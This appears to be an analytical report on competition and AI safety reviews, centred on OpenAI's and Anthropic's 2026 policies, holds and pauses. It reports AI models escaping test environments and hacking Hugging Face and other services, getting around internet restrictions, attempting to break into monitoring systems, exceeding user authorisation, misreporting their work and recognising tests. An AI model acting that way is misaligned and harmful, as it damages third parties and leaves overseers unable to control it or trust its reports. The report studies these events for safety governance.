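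At OpenAI, the dispute was over how much time testers had for safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch that May, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days, and several of its sources blamed the pressure to keep up with competitors. Some tests also used an earlier version of a model than the one customers received. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the versions were practically identical.

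A shorter review is not necessarily worse, because an automated test can run overnight and cover more cases than a person could in a month. However, automation helps less with some dangers that appear only when a skilled tester spends weeks adapting a model to a harmful task. To decide whether OpenAI's review got worse, an outsider would need to know which tests it dropped and what the hurried ones missed, and neither newspaper had that information.

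In 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to internal documents reported by NPR. A product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new or complex ones.

Faster review helps Meta compete with rivals such as TikTok, but automation would save money even for a company without rivals. Meta was also loosening its content rules at the time, after a change of government in Washington. Competition is therefore one of several plausible causes. Part of the review was not voluntary, because a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to assess privacy risks, but Meta still changed how it carried out the assessments.

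### OpenAI's holds and pauses in 2026

A company that can overrule its reviewers can also choose to listen to them. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

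OpenAI's internal checks had given it a chance to act sooner. By 4 July, the models' activity had caused an outage in the company's own systems. According to OpenAI, staff opened a security incident the next day, closed one known weakness, removed exposed passwords and similar credentials, and later rebuilt the affected system before letting the tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face came after the tests resumed. In its technical report, OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

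After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The expanded monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

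In another case, a test result led OpenAI's staff to conclude on 6 August that they could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

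OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating but concluded that the model's safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

That conclusion rested partly on a test that gave a model the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and an opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations. Both results can be correct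 because the two tests put the models in different situations, but they suggest that OpenAI's reviewers had incomplete evidence if they relied on their own test.

The August holds are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of premise 2. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold, at some cost, even when Anthropic, its closest rival, insisted that its own safety measures were sound enough that it didn't need to slow down. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and that their disagreement could have put their models on different release schedules.

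### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model got around a restriction on internet access during training and used a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the rule covered this alert. If it did, staff took far longer than the rule allowed, even though OpenAI had just spent weeks tightening its procedures.

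OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this only on 23 October. Outside evaluators had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems but had not verified the repairs to them.

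During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model did not reliably stay within what the user had authorised or tell the user what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify publicly. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it would have been useful to have a new model to show.

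Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain spoke of "a trade-off". Models sometimes gave up when a task became difficult, and according to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. The press accounts do not identify the person or committee who made the final decision, or give the score the model would have needed. Outsiders therefore cannot check the standard that Jain called a "bar".

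The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have troubled paying customers. A business that asks a model to reorganise its accounts wants to know what the model changed and wants nothing else changed. As with the test for deleted files, even a company in a hurry has a reason to listen to a review that finds such faults. The case is weaker evidence that companies will listen to reviews of harm to people who never buy the product, because they have less to gain from delaying a release to prevent it.

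The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after the missed October launch, depending on the intended date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and that OpenAI claimed its model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work. OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027.

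By December 2026, OpenAI was training its most capable models again and offering GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it had shelved. It is less clear whether the successor fixed the faults. Its system card, OpenAI's description of the model's safety tests, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests of whether the model acts as intended. But in the passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. This resembles one of the two faults Jain cited for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be much better than the shelved one, since OpenAI could have reduced the fault without removing it.

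The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. A model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can pass a review it should fail, even if the reviewers have plenty of time and the power to stop a launch.

### Did the design hold, or had the costs changed?

The case for OpenAI's design starts with the order of events in August. The company first published its framework in December 2023, years before Astra existed, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Staff tested the model, could not rule out that it had reached the level requiring stronger protection, and stopped the work that lacked that protection. GPT-6.1 Astra likewise failed internal tests before it harmed any customer. On this view, the reviews worked as a developer would hope, and the attack on Hugging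 Face the same summer was a coincidence.

But OpenAI had behaved differently when it faced no public disaster. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for hacking ability, the level below Critical. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its instructions, and that OpenAI did not clearly meet that requirement. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found the wording clear. No independent party could settle the question before the launch, so OpenAI's own reading prevailed.

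The decision to resume testing after the outage in early July supports the same conclusion. Staff had seen models break out of their assigned environment but treated this as a fault to repair rather than a reason to stop. Until then, the company had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools. After the attack, it extended its monitoring, tightened its security and began to rewrite the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

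The attack made carelessness riskier for OpenAI. Before July, a manager could regard an escape as unlikely and its consequences as unknown. Afterwards, OpenAI had a victim, public attention and other organisations to warn about what its models had done, more than 100 of them by October, and a second attack would have looked like negligence. In the invented launch in the first section, a month of review saved the company $5 million. Such an incident raises that figure without changing the reward for being first, so a review that had not been worth the delay may become worth it.

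Delay may also have become less risky for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than four weeks when OpenAI shelved its successor, so the company still had a leading product to sell. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower development, which may have made each less afraid that the other would use a delay to pull ahead. Neither condition applied in the same way in early August, when OpenAI slowed work on the model that became its flagship.

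The effects of the review design and the attack are hard to separate because every hold came after the attack. The attack probably did more to make OpenAI willing to wait, while the framework and the tests helped it decide when to wait. Without a threshold and test results, managers alarmed by the July attack might have tightened security around the models involved and left Astra alone. They might also have read the threshold as generously as they had read the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex if the attack had not happened. One launch in February is weak evidence for that last claim, and it would be much less plausible if a developer held a release despite having a close rival, no recent incident and no other leading product to sell.

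None of this makes premise 3 false for OpenAI, because the premise is only that a developer can weaken its review. OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results, decided when its safeguards were sufficient and restarted its own training. Its managers could have released GPT-6.1 Astra but decided not to. Whether a developer weakens its review depends on what it expects to gain or lose.

| Case | Ended before the decision | Saw the relevant information | Could change the outcome | Reported to outsiders | Evidence that competition weakened it |
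|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Never met | Never met | Advice only | Nothing to report | None |
| Axon's Taser drones, 2022 | For the police trial, but not for the school plan | For the police trial | Advice only | Yes, when members resigned | Very little |
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | No | No | Not consulted | Through a former OpenAI employee | Circumstantial |
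| Google's Bard, 2023 | Yes | Apparently | Managers went ahead | Through press reports | Strong for faster reviews, less direct for Bard |
| OpenAI's shortened tests, 2024 and 2025 | Disputed | Disputed | Unclear | In part | Accounts from people close to the testing |
| Meta's automated reviews, 2025 | Yes, often instantly | Depends on the product team's answers | Yes, by setting conditions | Through press reports | Plausible, along with cost and politics |
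| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes | In part | Yes, it delayed the work | Yes, by the company | None, as OpenAI slowed down despite a close rival |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Apparently | Yes, OpenAI shelved the model | In part, without scores | None, as OpenAI held back despite a close rival |

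## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI wrote the framework that led it to slow its work on Astra, and it also decided what the framework required. Most written safety commitments give the company both roles. A typical commitment has a danger threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, a promised response if it has, and someone who judges the result.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the main safety policy at the company that makes the Claude models, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. Anthropic's own experts assess whether a model can do this. If it can, the company promises safeguards including filters that block dangerous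 requests, controls on which trusted customers may bypass the filters, and protection against theft of the model. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final judgement and then inform the board.

Tests often don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Even a strictly worded promise may therefore do little to constrain a company, because managers in a hurry can conclude that a model falls just short of the threshold. They can also err towards caution, as Anthropic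 did with Claude Opus 4.

### Conditional and unconditional promises

An unconditional commitment applies whatever competitors do. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was close to unconditional. The company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

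Later policies made some safety commitments conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic now promises certain delays only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". OpenAI may "adjust" the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but it removed that sentence in September.

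The two kinds are less distinct in practice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found an exception even in Anthropic's 2023 policy. In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's policy had therefore been conditional for 16 months before the revision that made headlines.

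### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now promises only what it plans to do whatever others do, and separately lists what it recommends for the whole industry.

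Some of the promises are still firm. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Its own commitments differ most from its recommendations for all developers when it comes to the most advanced systems. If AI could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should have to show that even groups backed by leading states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and detailed logs of its development work, but does not guarantee that it will meet that standard.

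An appendix about competitors contains what remains of Anthropic's pledge to delay, which applies to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that accompany a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research.

| Position of competitors | What Anthropic promises for a highly capable model |
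|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one has such a model, or soon will, and has not contained the risk | No promise to delay |

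Anthropic does not state the last row, but it follows from the other two. It describes a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries people most. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and its policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. But Anthropic never needed a policy to allow it to pause, and the old pledge mattered because it seemed to take away the choice of whether to do so.

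These promises also depend on Anthropic concluding that it has built a highly capable model. In July 2026, it specified that AI progress at a constant or slowing rate would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Its reason was that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report from November, describes a review of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This does not put Anthropic over its threshold, which covers AI capabilities in general and uses a different starting point for the comparison. But it is close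 enough that how the threshold is defined could decide whether a promise to delay applies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge, which weakened the link between a bad result and a halt, but it improved reporting to outsiders. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and grades itself against published safety goals. At least 200 employees see the complete report. Outside reviewers must also examine it if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. They receive it at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so the company may decide before they finish. Anthropic hopes future reviews will finish earlier but does not promise this.

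#### Did competition cause the change?

Anthropic gave competition as a main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

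Anthropic's explanation that competition had changed its policy deserves more weight than most companies' attempts to blame their rivals, because the admission was embarrassing for a company that had built its reputation on caution. Anthropic also gave other reasons. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company reported that its policy had failed to create agreement about how dangerous its models were and that governments had been slow to act. It had also found specific lists of required controls too rigid.

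Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions to its safety policy had little obvious connection with rivals. In October 2024, for example, it doubled the permitted interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The company had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days. A looser rule therefore does not prove competitive pressure, and this one may have led to better tests.

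Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected competitors to behave that way. If its account is accurate, a company can weaken a commitment before any rival has taken advantage of it. This fits premise 2, but outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the decision.

### OpenAI's clause and risk relative to rivals

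OpenAI introduced its own clause about rivals in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk". Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Williams and colleagues describe several conditions that limit the clause allowing OpenAI to lower its safety requirements in response to a rival's model. The rival's model must have high or critical capability and lack comparable safeguards. OpenAI must find that lowering its own requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are demanding,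 but OpenAI decides whether they have been met.

The clause may not last in this form, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the attack on Hugging Face. In May, when it published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, OpenAI (2026) had still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's reasoning is based on marginal risk. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the six are much vaguer about this than others. Meta treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Amazon asks whether a model helps beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may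 not include rival models.

Measuring marginal risk is often sensible. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a computer system, a company prevents little harm by hiding the same explanation. Safety rules outside AI make similar comparisons, such as a European transport principle that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that principle uses good practice as the standard, while the clauses about rivals let a company compare itself with a badly protected competitor. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

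Before lowering its safeguards, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that lowering its own to match would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Each of these is hard to establish. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep their protections secret, and companies struggle to measure even their own models and protections. If a company overestimates a rival's model or overlooks some of its safeguards, it will weaken its own protections without good reason.

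When a company drops a protection to match a rival, the total risk can rise even if the company has perfect information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unprotected chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million. A rival with 10 million users and no protection harms 10 people. If a company with 90 million users then drops its own protection, it harms another 90, which raises the total from 10 to 100 even though neither product is worse than the other. Williams and colleagues also warn that someone could combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more damage than either would allow alone.

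The argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards is strongest for dangers that a single determined person could cause with any one available model. It is weak for harms that grow with the number of customers, especially when the product is popular.

### How small increases add up

A rule that allows only a small increase in risk can permit a large one if every developer uses it in turn. Suppose that each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. If that model has a risk of 1, the next release may reach 1.1, the second 1.21, and the third about 1.33. Eight such releases would multiply the risk by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, without any firm breaking its rule. Four companies that each release two models a year could therefore more than double the risk in a year.

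No company uses this exact rule, and nobody can measure catastrophic risk to within 10%. But the illustration shows how developers can assess each release honestly and still miss a gradual rise in total risk. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one developer abandons its safeguards and many others lower theirs at the same time.

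A fixed baseline would stop risk from ratcheting up. If developers compared every release with the original risk of 1, the eighth model's risk could be no higher than 1.1. Anthropic uses such a baseline in one part of its policy. To judge whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. The drawback is that a company that keeps an old baseline may continue paying for safeguards after freely available models have made them almost useless.

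OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would also stop the ratchet if companies could accurately measure the risk of each other's models. But suppose each developer overestimates the risk of the latest rival model by 20% and then makes its own model 10% less risky than that estimate. The true risk then rises by 8% with every release (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) and is 85% higher after eight releases, even though every company believes its model is safer than the rival's.

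Anthropic has two rules that could make such a drift easier to notice. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from others. And if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission. The second rule gives the board and the Trust a chance to refuse, but it sets no limit on how much total risk they can accept.

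### The case for and against pausing alone

The race models give some support to Anthropic's argument for a conditional promise. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's caution affects the public, so the public can be worse off if a careful developer drops out and a less careful one wins. In that case, Anthropic's old pledge might have increased the overall danger even while making its own models safer.

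The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause. A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead, but if it pauses for two years, it has probably lost its influence. The argument also assumes that competitors would carry on regardless, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down in response to a commitment they find believable. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports limiting how long a company will pause alone more than it supports dropping the promise to pause.

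The main objection is that a promise that lapses under competition gives the least protection when the public most needs it. A developer with a long lead has room to be careful even without a promise. A promise makes a difference when waiting could cause a developer to fall behind, which usually means that a rival is close. If that rival is also careless, Anthropic's appendix no longer requires the company to wait.

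Conditional promises can also encourage cooperation, because each company assures the others that it will be careful if they are. But Anthropic's version requires strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are being careful. A single careless developer would release Anthropic from the promise, and so would a secretive one, because nobody can confirm its safeguards, even if they are excellent. The more companies at the frontier, the more likely at least one will be careless or secretive.

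A developer that breaks its safety commitments also loses trust. Thezvi credits Anthropic with openly announcing that it would not keep its earlier commitments, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future agreements between developers and governments harder.

Conditional promises may affect how courts judge negligence. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. Once voluntary safeguards are common, they can therefore become a standard that even companies without a written policy must meet. But if developers lower their safeguards to match one another, a company accused of negligence could point to its competitors to argue that its own practice was normal.

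#### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless postponed the main initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

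By those figures, Anthropic risked its position among American companies but very little of the American lead over China. The delay is therefore a fair test of whether a developer will wait when rivals are close behind, but it provides little evidence about whether one would accept a pause long enough to lose the race.

The delay did Anthropic less harm than it might have at another time. The company had raised $81 billion from its stock market listing eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic was also under pressure from people who care about safety. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its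 headquarters on the day of the listing, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company.

This pause and OpenAI's holds earlier in the year show that developers sometimes wait without a strict promise to do so, but such promises may still be necessary. Anthropic chose the length of its delay and will judge for itself whether to extend it. It is also testing a rule to wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Amodei proposes that lawmakers require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

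Amodei concludes that only a law can make every company comply. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, is more critical of the companies. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might never have escalated if companies had pushed earlier to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Both accept that a voluntary promise is unreliable in a race. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

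### How well companies have kept their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, protect them from theft and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

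The average score was 54%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each scored at least 60% and signed in the first group in July 2023. Apple, which signed last, had only about five months to act on its commitments before the study's cut-off date. The top six compete hard with one another, which seems to contradict the idea that competition makes developers neglect their promises. But they are also rich, closely watched and used to publishing information about their models, which may explain their higher scores.

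A low score may also mean that a company did the work but did not disclose it. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish their work, and companies have good reason to keep security details secret. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights mostly do not develop their own models. Wang and colleagues accept these limits and recommend that future commitments include public reporting. They also could not tell whether high-scoring companies had changed their behaviour or had only promised what they were already doing.

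The study also ended before the revisions of 2025 and 2026. The best-known scorecard for those is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds.

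The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its grades also depend largely on what the companies disclose, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral, one of the four, objected that the method penalises developers who let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution. But the finding about pause commitments is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new policies, and the published changes at Anthropic and OpenAI support it.

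Neither scorecard measures competition, and the dates of the revisions may not reflect it either. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their clauses on marginal risk in February 2025, the month of an international AI summit in Paris. Wildeford noted at the time that companies were rushing to publish safety frameworks of any kind for the summit, so the shared timing doesn't necessarily mean that the four companies were responding to the same competitive pressure.

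## Outside evaluators and checks between rival companies

Graders who rely on published documents cannot find a problem that a company has missed or left out. Someone outside the company has to examine the models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct rivals, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first joint evaluation of its kind.

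Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models to keep them from interrupting the tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying it used long, simulated, high-stakes situations to catch behaviour that ordinary testing tends to miss. In these tests, o3 was better aligned (it acted more as its developer intended) than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

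Anthropic's result for o3 is more believable than most companies' statements about safety because it favoured Anthropic's closest competitor. But the exercise did not cover training data, unreleased models or GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about three weeks before the results came out. The companies tested public models, which any customer can query, so neither had to reveal much.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked how the industry could set a standard for collaboration despite the billions invested and the competition for talent and users, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. TechCrunch, which interviewed him, reported that Anthropic had recently cut off a different OpenAI team for allegedly breaking a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. Zaremba said the two events were unrelated.

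It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. The evaluators they announced in autumn 2026 were independent organisations, not rival developers.

### When an evaluator needs a trade secret

To find out why a model deceives its users, an evaluator may need to know which behaviour the developer rewarded during training. A competitor could use the same information to build a better model, so the developer has a reason to withhold it. Competition can therefore weaken a review even when the developer wants it and has time for it.

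Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would lose $1 billion in sales if its closest rival learned its training method, and that its managers see a 1% chance of a leak through an evaluator. Sharing the method then has an expected cost of $10 million. If the review would save the company only $5 million in lawsuits and lost reputation, the managers will refuse to share it, even if the review would not delay the launch. Without a rival, a leak would cost the company no sales, and the managers would have no commercial reason to refuse. Premise 1 is therefore too narrow if it counts only the time and products a company loses to a review, because a review can also expose the company's secrets.

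Engineers can remove part of this problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits. AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google so that Google couldn't prepare the model for them, and Google wanted to hide the model's weights. Both approved the code in advance. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into a sealed part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

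This method protects both sides when the evaluator only needs to know how a finished model responds. It helps much less when the evaluator wants to read training records or ask an engineer why a test was dropped. It also does not guarantee that the public learns anything. AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

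Outside testing used to happen late and informally. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* states that the company has supported independent tests of early model versions before release since GPT-4. But in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, with no formal arrangements or promises of access. Even a government body could lack information. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

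The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for earlier access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in September that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo called for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

Amodei had proposed something similar on 12 September, as the first step in his plan to slow AI development. He wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

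### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

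METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval before they publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the computations inside AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assessor's work.

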